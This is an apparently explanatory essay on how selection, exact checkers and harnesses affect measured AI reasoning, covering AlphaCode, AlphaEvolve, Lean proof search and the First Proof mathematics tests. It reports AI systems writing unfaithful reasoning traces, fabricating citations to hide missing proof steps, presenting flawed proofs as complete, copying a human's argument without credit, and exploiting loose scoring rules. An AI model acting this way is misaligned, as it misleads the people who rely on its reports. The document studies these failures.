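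Land had first tried a judge that scored each candidate by whether its reasoning seemed logically consistent. It failed because several rules can fit the example grids. A trace can apply one of them correctly and still get the wrong grid, so sound reasoning isn't enough to identify the right answer. The final judges had trouble with such cases too. In one puzzle, the examples show water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls. Most candidates ignored the walls, and a judge dismissed as outliers the few that handled them correctly.

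For one more grid, every candidate was wrong, and the judges got it right by combining parts of several attempts. This brought the total to 128, although under strict scoring the judges would count as having solved this grid rather than selected an answer. They may also have solved some of the seven recovered grids themselves, since GPT-5.2 alone solved 52.9% of the non-public puzzles. Land compared the judges with a vote, but did not test them with the candidates or their explanations removed. A complete run cost about $2,400, so he relied mainly on analysing a single run. He had also tuned the judge settings on the same public puzzles, and all three judges read the candidates in the same order, which may have favoured some positions.

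### Whether the trace produced the answer

Even a judge that understands every step can assess only the text. A trace is *valid* if its steps support the answer, and *faithful* if the model used those steps to reach it. Suppose a model recalls the answer to a problem from its training data and then writes an elegant derivation. In a second sample, it works out the same answer with a clumsy calculation and writes that down. A judge looking for the best argument will pick the elegant derivation, although the model didn't use it to reach the answer. This matters to someone who wants to know how the model got there, but not to someone who only needs a correct proof.

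Researchers test faithfulness by changing or removing parts of a trace and checking whether the answer changes. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, describes several such studies. In 2025, Kambhampati's group found that replacing correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't lower a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Even a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still got the right solution. Another 2025 study, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely reduced accuracy. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that a string of dots could sometimes work as well as a written chain of thought.

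These results make it unsafe to assume that a trace is faithful, but they don't show that traces have no effect on the answer. A step can have no effect because it is redundant, as when a model checks the same sum twice and removing one check changes nothing. By the same figures, 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. Every researcher whom Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

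Kambhampati hypothesizes that writing a trace mainly helps a model retrieve something close to the answer, much as mumbling related words can jog a person's memory, so the trace's content would matter less than it seems to. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says the company's model reasons "like a human would". He attributes some earlier results critical of reasoning models to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement for the leading systems, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces.

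Users often see a justification written for them, which can make a wrong answer harder to catch. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether answers were correct, first from the answer alone and then with the justification. They followed Tulu 3.1 8B, an open model, through its training. At one stage, the justifications let the judges catch 71.7% of the wrong GSM8K answers that they had accepted from the answer alone. After further training on which responses raters preferred, the share fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training made the wrong justifications more fluent and removed signs of error.

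The justifications didn't help people much either. In a small study, 19 students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Rewriting the justifications in a more polished style didn't help the automatic judges. Comparing a justification with other samples for the same question and pointing out inconsistencies did help them in mathematics, much as comparing solutions in pairs had helped Gemini.

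Land's judges also read text written for a reader. His prompt asked the models for an explanation detailed enough that someone could reconstruct the solution, and a model can write one after it has found the answer. When a model wrote a program, however, running it produced the grid. The judge can't tell how the model came up with the program, but it can follow exactly how the program gets from the puzzle to the answer.

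## Program search and formal proof: a checker decides

Running a program on inputs with known outputs is a more reliable test than having a judge read the code, because the judge can misread it. In programming and formal mathematics, developers can therefore leave much of the selection to an exact checker, a program that accepts a candidate only if it meets a formal specification.

### AlphaCode: a million programs, ten submissions

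DeepMind's AlphaCode took part in simulated programming contests. A contest problem describes a task in words and usually gives one or two example tests, which are inputs with their correct outputs. The contest's server then runs each submission on further tests that competitors can't see. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe how the system works:

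1. Train a model on public code, then on contest problems with correct and incorrect solutions.
2. For a new problem, sample up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt make the programs more varied.
3. Run every program on the example tests and drop those that fail. This removes about 99% of them.
4. Have a second model write more test inputs. Run the remaining programs on these, and group programs that give the same outputs.
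5. Submit one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

Nobody knows the correct outputs for the inputs in step 4, so the inputs only show which programs behave alike. The text of long programs, like that of essays and proofs, can't be compared in a vote, but the programs' outputs can. Starting with the largest group worked best, perhaps because wrong programs, like wrong answers to word problems, seldom agree with each other. The correct group only has to be among the ten largest, not the largest as in an ordinary vote.

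On 117 problems published after the training data, the largest AlphaCode model solved 21.0% with a thousand samples per problem and 34.2% with a million. When Li and colleagues picked the submissions at random instead, extra samples didn't help. In ten contests, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants.

Choosing one program from a million takes 19.9 bits of selection. AlphaCode's own steps cut the million programs to ten, which accounts for 16.6 bits, and the hidden tests account for the other 3.3. This is a lot of selection, but far too little to specify a 25-line program. Copying whole solutions from the training data would not have solved any of these problems. The results are good evidence that the model could sometimes solve new problems but was unreliable.

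Tests can also accept wrong programs. Li and colleagues read one accepted solution to each of 50 problems from several test sets. On Chen and colleagues' set for Codex, which has about eight tests per problem, 30% of these solutions were wrong. The solutions came from one of AlphaCode's smaller models, so the rate for Codex may be different, but the 77.5% that Codex scored with a test suite probably includes some wrong programs. On their own contest problems, Li and colleagues cut the rate from 62% to 4%, mainly by increasing the number of tests to about 200 per problem. Drawing more samples tends to make the problem worse, as it can with learned scorers.

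### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: varying the best programs

FunSearch, introduced by Google DeepMind (2023), builds on its best earlier candidates, whereas AlphaCode draws each sample independently. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, applies FunSearch to problems such as finding how many points a cap set can have. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. Each point is a list of coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different.

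Two coordinates give nine points, and the largest cap set has four. Eight coordinates give 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496. FunSearch's candidates are short programs that build a set. An evaluator runs each program, checks the set for lines and returns its size as the score. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a set of 496 points needs only about 123,000 checks, one for each pair. FunSearch found a program that builds a larger set, and the score was enough to show the improvement even without the largest possible size being known.

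Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a more general successor:

1. The user writes an evaluation function and an initial program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change.
2. The harness draws a program to improve from a database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a Gemini model for changes.
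4. It applies the changes and evaluates the new program. If the user has set up tests of increasing difficulty, a program that does badly on the easy ones goes no further.
5. It adds the program and its score to the database, and returns to step 2.

When the database is full, it ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some of them, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). When the search ends, the user gets the best program found.

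As in Loom, selection also influences later candidates, so the search can reach programs that the model would rarely write on its first attempt. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, while FunSearch used millions, but AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models and gives them more context, so the difference can't be attributed to feedback alone.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice.

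People still decide what counts as a better program. The evaluator is "typically provided by the user", according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which Tao co-wrote. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. A published run may therefore come after many others that people rejected, and the number of samples in that run doesn't account for this selection.

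A poorly written scoring rule can also let invalid answers score well. Suppose an evaluator for packing circles into a square ignores overlaps smaller than a millionth of a unit. The search could then appear to set a record by letting every circle overlap slightly. Gao and colleagues measured the same over-optimisation with reward models, although a user can usually fix an exact rule once someone notices the loophole.

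### Lean as a filter

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules and from results already proved. If one of five candidates is a valid proof, Lean will identify it. Accuracy after selection therefore equals pass@5, and the generation-verification gap is zero.

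*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a Lean-guided search adds to sampling. It tested two inexpensive models on the 244 test theorems of miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics written in Lean. With one attempt per theorem, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved 55.7% and GPT-6 Luna 48.4%. With five, they proved 71.7% and 61.1%. The five attempts weren't independent draws, because the prompt asked for five different proofs in a single reply.

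An accepted proof can contain very little reasoning by the model. The median proof from these first attempts had three lines for Haiku and two for Luna. A line can call a tactic, a program that tries to construct part of the proof. The prompt's examples include one-word proofs such as "omega", a tactic for arithmetic with whole numbers. If such a proof works, the model has chosen the right tactic and Lean has used it to construct the proof.

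VERITAS runs its search only on the theorems that the first five attempts left unproved:

1. When Lean rejects a proof, the harness keeps the steps before the error and records what remains to be proved.
2. It tries to replace the failing step with standard tactics, without calling the model.
3. If this doesn't finish the proof, it picks a promising partial proof. It shows the model the remaining goal, the attempts that failed there, Lean's error messages and some possibly useful results from Lean's library.
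4. The model writes six ways to finish the proof, and Lean checks them.
5. The harness repeats this up to ten times, or only twice if the model had estimated that the theorem was probably out of reach.

One of the theorems is that any whole number above 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. All five of Haiku's first attempts failed at the same step. They assumed that the number was below 64 and relied on a tactic to show that its cube root was below 4, which the tactic couldn't do. The harness kept the earlier steps because Lean had confirmed them. Haiku then wrote out the missing argument, that a cube root of 4 or more would make the number at least 64, and Lean accepted the completed proof.

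### What the search added and what it cost

The search proved 37 more theorems with Haiku and 53 more with Luna, which brought the totals to 86.9% and 82.8%. Acharya and colleagues also reimplemented three earlier methods and started them from the same five attempts.

| Method | Haiku, proved of 244 | Luna, proved of 244 | Cost of the search, Haiku / Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 136 | 118 | none |
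| Five attempts | 175 | 149 | none |
| Proof sketches, no feedback to the model | 177 | 153 | $1.87 / $2.69 |
| Whole proofs, with the model's notes on its errors | 205 | 186 | $2.48 / $2.85 |
| One step at a time, with Lean's errors | 209 | 193 | $2.32 / $3.47 |
| VERITAS | 212 | 202 | $0.77 / $1.36 |
| VERITAS, with Lean's errors hidden from the model | 208 | 197 | $0.63 / $1.54 |

The first five attempts at all 244 theorems cost $0.67 with Haiku and $0.89 with Luna, so the search more than doubled the total cost. It took about three minutes per remaining theorem with Haiku and five with Luna. The search was still much cheaper than the other methods. With Haiku, it proved three more theorems than the step-by-step method, but that difference is within noise.

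It is harder to say how much of the gain came from Lean's feedback, because the study has no run with more than five plain attempts. VERITAS could write up to 60 further candidates for a theorem, and some might have succeeded without feedback. Going from one attempt to five added 39 theorems with Haiku and 31 with Luna. The proof-sketch method gave the model no feedback and added only two and four theorems in six more rounds. This suggests that repetition alone achieves little, but the method writes proofs differently, so it doesn't test plain resampling.

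The version in the last row of the table no longer gave the model the rejected attempts or Lean's error messages. It proved four fewer theorems with Haiku and five fewer with Luna. Luna's drop could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 11 fewer theorems to one more. This version still used Lean's output to keep confirmed steps and repair failed ones.

Repairs produced a substantial part of the gain. Ten of Haiku's 37 additional proofs and 17 of Luna's 53 came from rereading the rejected first attempts, before any new call to the model. A filter that only accepts or rejects would have discarded these attempts.

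On harder problems, the search helped less in absolute terms. Haiku proved 10 of 55 combinatorics problems with five attempts and 17 with the search.

### When the checker's messages enter the answer

A plain rejection contains little information when most candidates fail. If 1% of candidates pass, a verdict of yes or no provides on average

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}.$$

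The proofs that Haiku completed during the search had a median length of 13 lines. For a proof of that length, a message that identifies the failing line can add at most $\log_2 13 \approx 3.7$ bits. Lean also prints the remaining goal in full, which can add much more.

AlphaCode's example tests remove programs but don't influence what the model writes, because it writes each program without learning how the others did. A checker's messages can influence what the model writes when they are included in the next prompt.

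One example is Fermat's little theorem, which says that $a^p - a$ is divisible by $p$ whenever $p$ is prime. Four of Haiku's five first attempts cited a result by a name that doesn't exist in Lean's library. Lean reported the unknown name, the harness looked up similar names that do exist, and Haiku's next proof used one of them and passed. The general argument was already in the rejected attempt, but the correct name came from the harness. In other cases the harness did more, completing 12 of Haiku's 37 additional proofs and 25 of Luna's 53 with its own tactics.

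A VERITAS proof is therefore evidence about the model, Lean and the harness together, and the result with one attempt is the better measure of the model. The feedback isn't a Clever Hans effect, because Lean, like VAL in the LLM-Modulo loop, has no solution to reveal. People who write proofs in Lean read the same messages, and a person who uses them to finish a proof has still proved the theorem, though we would learn less about what that person can do on paper.

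AlphaEvolve is somewhere in between. The model gets a score for how good a program was but not which line to change, although users can add more detailed feedback.

### Passing the check and solving the problem

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that this doesn't show that the statement expresses the intended problem or that the result is new. Even miniF2F, which researchers have used for years, has several statements that are false or trivial as written in Lean. A prover gets full credit for proving a trivial statement but none for noticing that a statement is false.

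In January 2026, a Lean statement of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős did not capture the intended problem. Problem 728 on a website that collects Erdős's questions asks how large $a+b-n$ can be if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. This is too easy without restrictions on $a$ and $b$. If $b = n$, the two products are identical and $a+b-n$ equals $a$, which can be arbitrarily large. Erdős presumably meant to exclude such cases, but the website's wording was vague.

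Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, reports that on 4 January Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, which had worked from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof was formally correct, but it settled only one reading of the question. Participants in the website's forum discussed what Erdős had meant and concluded that the result was partial. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the reading they had agreed on, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a second proof. It shows that $a+b-n$ can be as large as any chosen multiple of $\log n$ even when $a$ and $b$ lie between $\varepsilon n$ and $(1-\varepsilon)n$. The forum accepted it as a full solution.

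Both proofs met their specifications, so Lean's check gave no basis for preferring the second theorem to the first. People had to decide which statement was the intended problem. They didn't need to know a proof, but they did need to know what a trivial answer would look like and what had probably interested Erdős.

Some automatic checks establish less than a proof. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) collected 113 mostly unsolved problems with programs that check the answers. If a problem asks for an object with certain properties, the program checks that the submitted object has all of them, so acceptance shows that such an object exists. If a problem asks for an exact formula for a number, the program compares the formula's value with the known value to as many as 20 digits. The prompt shows at most five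 significant figures of the number, which makes it harder to fit a formula to it. A match to 20 digits is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but Wang, Motwani and colleagues treat such a formula as a conjecture until someone proves it.

Lean's acceptance of a proof also doesn't show that a model understood why its answer is correct. The solution to problem 728 was at first hard for people to follow. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, and Sothanaphan used ChatGPT to turn the result into ordinary mathematics, then checked and rewrote it himself. The main idea in his version is to find a number that produces many carries when doubled in several bases at once. Lean would have accepted the same proof from a program that found it by trying steps at random. GPT-5.2 Pro's informal argument and its ability to extend that argument when the question changed are better evidence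 of understanding, but Lean assessed neither.

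## First Proof: research mathematics with and without human selection

Mathematicians still write most research proofs in ordinary language rather than in Lean, so other people have to read a new proof to check it. First Proof is a series of tests of how well AI systems write such proofs. The organisers, who are mathematicians, use problems that researchers have solved but not published, so that models can't have learned the solutions in training. In February 2026, participants ran their own systems and could choose which attempts to show. In June and October, the organisers ran the systems and had referees grade whatever they produced.

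### February: people choose the attempts

Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, published ten questions from their own research on 6 February, as Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less, which the group kept encrypted until 13 February. The rules didn't allow people to contribute mathematical ideas, but the organisers didn't enforce this or formally grade the answers.

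OpenAI tried all ten problems with a model it was still training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. They passed on expert feedback and asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof. They also had it exchange drafts with ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they published "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

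The model changed during the week. James R. Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said it could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start, then problem 6, and two days later problem 4. OpenAI could therefore choose among versions of the model as well as among attempts.

Selecting from even a few attempts can raise a score substantially. If a model proves each of ten statements in 30% of attempts, it would average 3 proofs with one attempt at each statement, and 7.6 with four attempts if correct proofs were always recognised. OpenAI didn't say how many attempts it meant by "a few". It published examples of its prompts, but these simulate the conversations rather than record them.

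Because the answers were encrypted, OpenAI's staff couldn't steer the model towards a known proof, the way von Osten had steered Clever Hans towards a known sum. They and the experts they consulted also had to judge the proofs without the answers to compare them with. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, first announced that at least six solutions had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI later withdrew its claim about one of them, problem 2, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, which left at least five.

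Human suggestions to retry particular strategies are harder to assess than the choice of a final attempt. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, siliconreckoner objects that such human input was strictly against the rules. In OpenAI's defence, the strategies seem to have come from the model, and a person only pointed to one of them. If there were four strategies, choosing one is at most 2 bits of selection. But knowing which approach is worth pursuing further is a large part of a mathematician's skill, and a model that abandons the right approach until a person sends it back hasn't solved the problem by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

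### Aletheia and the public models

Google DeepMind used Aletheia, an agent built on its reasoning model Gemini Deep Think. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia as writing, checking and correcting an argument repeatedly until it reaches a conclusion that it treats as reliable. It can also search the web for theorems and papers. Deep Think may add another stage of selection, since *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes an internal version that explores several branches of a proof at once and can combine them before it answers. Such a system can therefore generate and discard many candidates before it returns a single proof, even if no person intervenes.

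*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that Aletheia scored six. A problem counted if a majority of the expert assessors accepted the solution, so some assessors may have doubted a proof that passed.

The counting rule also matters when a system offers two proofs of the same statement, because assessors who count the problem as solved if either proof is correct are doing part of the selection. A system whose proofs are each right half the time, independently of each other, would score 75% under this rule. If it had to choose one proof in advance, it would score 50% unless it could select the better one. Liu gives only the total for Aletheia, which isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

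The organisers tried two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, before releasing the problems. They wrote that the best public systems struggled with many of the questions when given only one chance to answer. The Sociable reports that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. Gazzetta's *Πέρασε η AI το πιο δύσκολο τεστ μαθηματικών* adds that these were problems 9 and 10, the same two that OpenAI's model solved first, and that one of the proofs was nearly identical to an existing one.

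In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested whether a language model could filter out invalid proofs, using 21 proofs that experts had already classified. Most came from First Proof, including some by Aletheia and OpenAI. When given each proof as a whole, the model caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed made false mathematics look rigorous in areas where the model's knowledge was limited.

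Sun then had the model write out every step in more detail and give a source or proof for each outside result it used. This version rejected all 10 invalid proofs but also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of these assumed that a certain group is linear, as specialists in the field do by convention, but the model did not accept the assumption. Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that such a checker is safe to rely on, because a checker that accepts a quarter of invalid proofs would still reject ten in a row about 6% of the time.

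### June: one shot and blind referees

After the first round, the organisers couldn't always tell how much of the work people had done by guiding or coaxing the models, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. So they ran the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Each system had 24 hours to return its solutions in a one-shot run, so nobody could prompt it again or choose among its answers.

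Only systems that used publicly available models could enter. Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos were absent because the organisers couldn't have ruled out human help, according to Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. The four entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams.

The organisers recruited 30 expert referees and replaced the systems' names with animal names. Two or three referees read each solution and gave it one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The editors then gave each solution a single verdict, and those with either of the two best verdicts passed. A proof with a small gap could still pass if the referee was confident that an expert could fix the gap without the correction needing review.

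| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | 5.8 hours |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept producing errors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, so ProofCouncil would probably have solved it too. At least four of Momus's calls also showed signs of timeouts or similar faults, so its score may be too low.

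### What the harnesses added

The harnesses made the final selection before refereeing. Abouzaid and colleagues name the models that each harness calls and link to its code, but they don't describe how it chooses among drafts. Their cost table gives some indirect evidence of how it does so.

ProofCouncil spent $215 in total on problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also solved. It spent about $2,970 on the other five and solved two of them. One would expect this pattern from a harness that stops when its own checks pass and otherwise keeps trying. The Moonshot Harness, by contrast, spent $480 on problem 7, which all four systems solved, but only $208 on problem 4, which none solved. Momus spent between $61 and $198 on every problem.

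ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had no harness. The organisers sent it one prompt per problem, telling it to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof.

Three of the systems used the same main model on the same problems, so their results test fairly directly what a harness adds. ProofCouncil solved six of the nine problems it completed, while the single query solved four of them, as *ProofCouncil* (2026) also notes. The two additional problems were 3 and 5. The Moonshot Harness solved the same five problems as the single query, at 41 times the cost. It came closer on problem 8, where the referees asked for major revisions rather than rejecting the proof, but did worse on problem 10.

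Each system ran only once, so luck may explain some of the difference in their results. ProofCouncil's run cost as much as running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems 27 times. The extra runs might also have solved problems 3 and 5, but the user would have had to pick out the good proofs.

ProofCouncil also called GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, so its gain may come partly from using several models.

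### Seven of ten, with the referees as the filter

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the four systems together solved seven of the ten problems, but no single system solved that many. The seven include problems 3 and 5, which only ProofCouncil solved, and problem 6, for which ProofCouncil had no solution. Seven is therefore a best-of-four score that relies on the referees to identify the correct proofs.

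Without referees, a user who ran all four systems would have paid $9,116 and received three or four proofs for each problem. Picking one at random each time would have given a correct proof for 4.4 of the ten problems on average. The combined score is 2.6 problems higher, and this difference is the generation-verification gap. A user who always picked ProofCouncil's proof would have got six correct.

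Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best model's result as "six or seven". That range fits ProofCouncil if problem 6 is judged generously, and it is separate from the seven for all systems combined.

The problems had also been screened. In April, their authors tried them on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at high settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers later used. The authors couldn't try GPT-5.5 Pro because it was available only with data retention, and they didn't want the problems to leak.

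This screening made the test harder than a random sample of research problems, though perhaps not by much. The organisers discarded only two candidate problems at this stage, both because an existing result nearly settled the question. If they had kept both and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved them, it would have scored 7 of 12 (58%) instead of 5 of 10 (50%). Momus was at a particular disadvantage because its main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was one of the models that had already failed on all ten problems.

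### Gaps at the hardest step

The referees' comments are better evidence about reasoning than the totals, because they show where the proofs failed. The systems tended to explain the routine parts of an argument in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest step. Some claimed that the step followed from "standard arguments", and some cited a paper that didn't contain the result.

The clearest case is Problem 4, in which the mathematician Larry Guth asked for a proof of an inequality about maps between four-dimensional rectangles. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the inequality from a theorem that was essentially the same statement. It attributed the theorem to one of Guth's own papers, but that paper contains no such theorem.

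Other gaps were less obvious. Problem 5 was to determine whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it can't, but its proof cited a theorem as if it held at every starting point, when it only holds at almost every one. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. A non-expert choosing the best of a few attempts might therefore have kept this proof, which was presented as complete.

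In problem 3, both the Moonshot Harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on two lemmas that they attributed to published work, but the sources didn't contain either lemma. One of ChatGPT's two lemmas was close to Csóka's conjecture, which is still open, so its proof relied on an unsolved problem cited as a known result.

These failures suggest that the systems can often find the step a proof depends on even when they cannot carry it out. They also show why a checker that looks for a complete and well-organised argument may choose badly, because a false citation can make a proof with a missing step look complete. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro asked for "complete proofs or careful citations". The instruction not to return without a complete proof may have made false citations more likely, although nobody tested that.

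Some systems disclosed their failures. ProofCouncil made real progress on problem 4 and stated clearly that it hadn't proved the main result. The Moonshot Harness listed conditions that would have settled problem 5 and acknowledged that it hadn't established them. Partial answers like these are more useful to a mathematician than false proofs, but partial answers and false proofs both received the verdict "reject".

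### Borrowed and original arguments

A correct proof can also mislead readers about how much the model contributed. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who in 2025 published a proof that a paper Möbius band must be longer than √3 times its width. For First Proof, he changed the setting so that a system couldn't simply apply his theorem. Before the test, he predicted in writing that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its argument to the new setting. He thought a good graduate student who knew his solution could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years.

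All three systems that solved the problem translated Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, using the same terms and the labels B, T, D and H, but didn't cite it. The Moonshot Harness cited two older works on the subject but not Schwartz's paper. A referee, apparently Schwartz himself, called the omission "pretty shocking". According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a journal would have flagged a human author for plagiarism.

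The borrowing didn't affect the verdicts, because the grading rules passed any correct and comprehensible proof, even if its citations were bad. But it matters a lot for judging reasoning. The solutions show that the systems could adapt a proof to a new setting, which the models used for screening had failed to do, but not that a system could have found Schwartz's central idea. ProofCouncil deserves more credit for the second half of the problem, where it built an example from six triangles that surprised the referees.

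Borrowing is also easy to miss, although copied labels revealed it in problem 2. According to Gazzetta, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said after the February round that it is often harder to judge whether a proof is original than whether it is correct.

Some of the other solutions are better evidence of original reasoning. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5 used a known tool differently from the human authors and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The human authors had needed four to five weeks and a team with complementary skills to solve the problem. Problem 9 asked for a way to count certain coefficients. The three solutions that passed gave three different correct answers, none of which matched the human one.

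Solving Problem 7 required understanding a new definition. The question was whether a certain space can always be shrunk to a point. All four systems found examples where it can't, including Momus, which solved no other problem. But the problem isn't very hard once one understands the definition. The human authors found their counterexample after a few hours, most of which they had spent trying to prove that none existed.

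### Comparing February with June

The headline scores of the two rounds are similar. In February, OpenAI claimed at least five correct proofs with human selection, and Aletheia had six. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five problems and ProofCouncil solved six, without human selection. The rounds differed in too many other ways for the scores to show whether human selection made much difference.

The June models were several months newer than the public models tried in February. The June problems allowed longer proofs and had passed a stricter screening. In February, the organisers had kept problems 9 and 10 even though a public model could solve them. Blind referees decided the June results, while OpenAI's count of five is its own estimate, based on expert feedback.

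The February round doesn't isolate the effect of selection either. OpenAI's model solved at least three more problems than the public models, but it was also newer and had many more attempts. To isolate the effect, someone would have to run one fixed model several times on the same problems and keep every attempt. Blind referees could then grade them all, and the organisers could compare the first attempts with those an expert or a harness would have chosen.

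### October: nine of ten

In the third round, the organisers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October on ten new problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. The systems again had one attempt, 24 hours and no human input. First Proof (2026) reports the main results, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores of all five systems.

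| System | Main model | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 | not in the summary |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 | not in the summary |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the best-of-five score is 10 out of 10. As in June, achieving that score would require somebody to recognise the right proof.

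First Proof states that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. The OpenAI model did, going from five to seven. ProofCouncil went from six to nine, which is a gain of two only if its June count includes the problem it lost to technical errors.

A harness can also make a model perform worse. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than a plain query to Astra. ProofCouncil solved two more than the plain query, but it cost 52 times as much and could also call other models. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Astra Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 among them. A harness can't select a correct proof if the model never produces one. Spending money on a harness didn't help Humanize, whose solutions all had major errors, and reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025.

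The referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. A problem without a submission got zero. This scoring gives a system a reason to judge its own work before submitting it. If a right proof always scored 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting would raise the expected score only when the proof was more likely to be right than wrong.

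Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems. Three of its five solutions were correct (60%), while GPT-6 Astra scored 70% across all ten. Declining may have prevented several wrong submissions, but the proofs Siege submitted were no more reliable than Astra's.

Borrowing without credit became less common but didn't disappear. The referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores, which First Proof attributes to weak exposition.

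Refereeing took a lot of effort, and others who use the same problems may look for an easier check. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* also tested its own harness, Ansatz, on the October problems, using a second language model to compare the results with the published answers but not to review the proofs. Such a check would have accepted ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 in June, which was correct despite a faulty proof.

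## Open problems in mathematics: which attempts get reported

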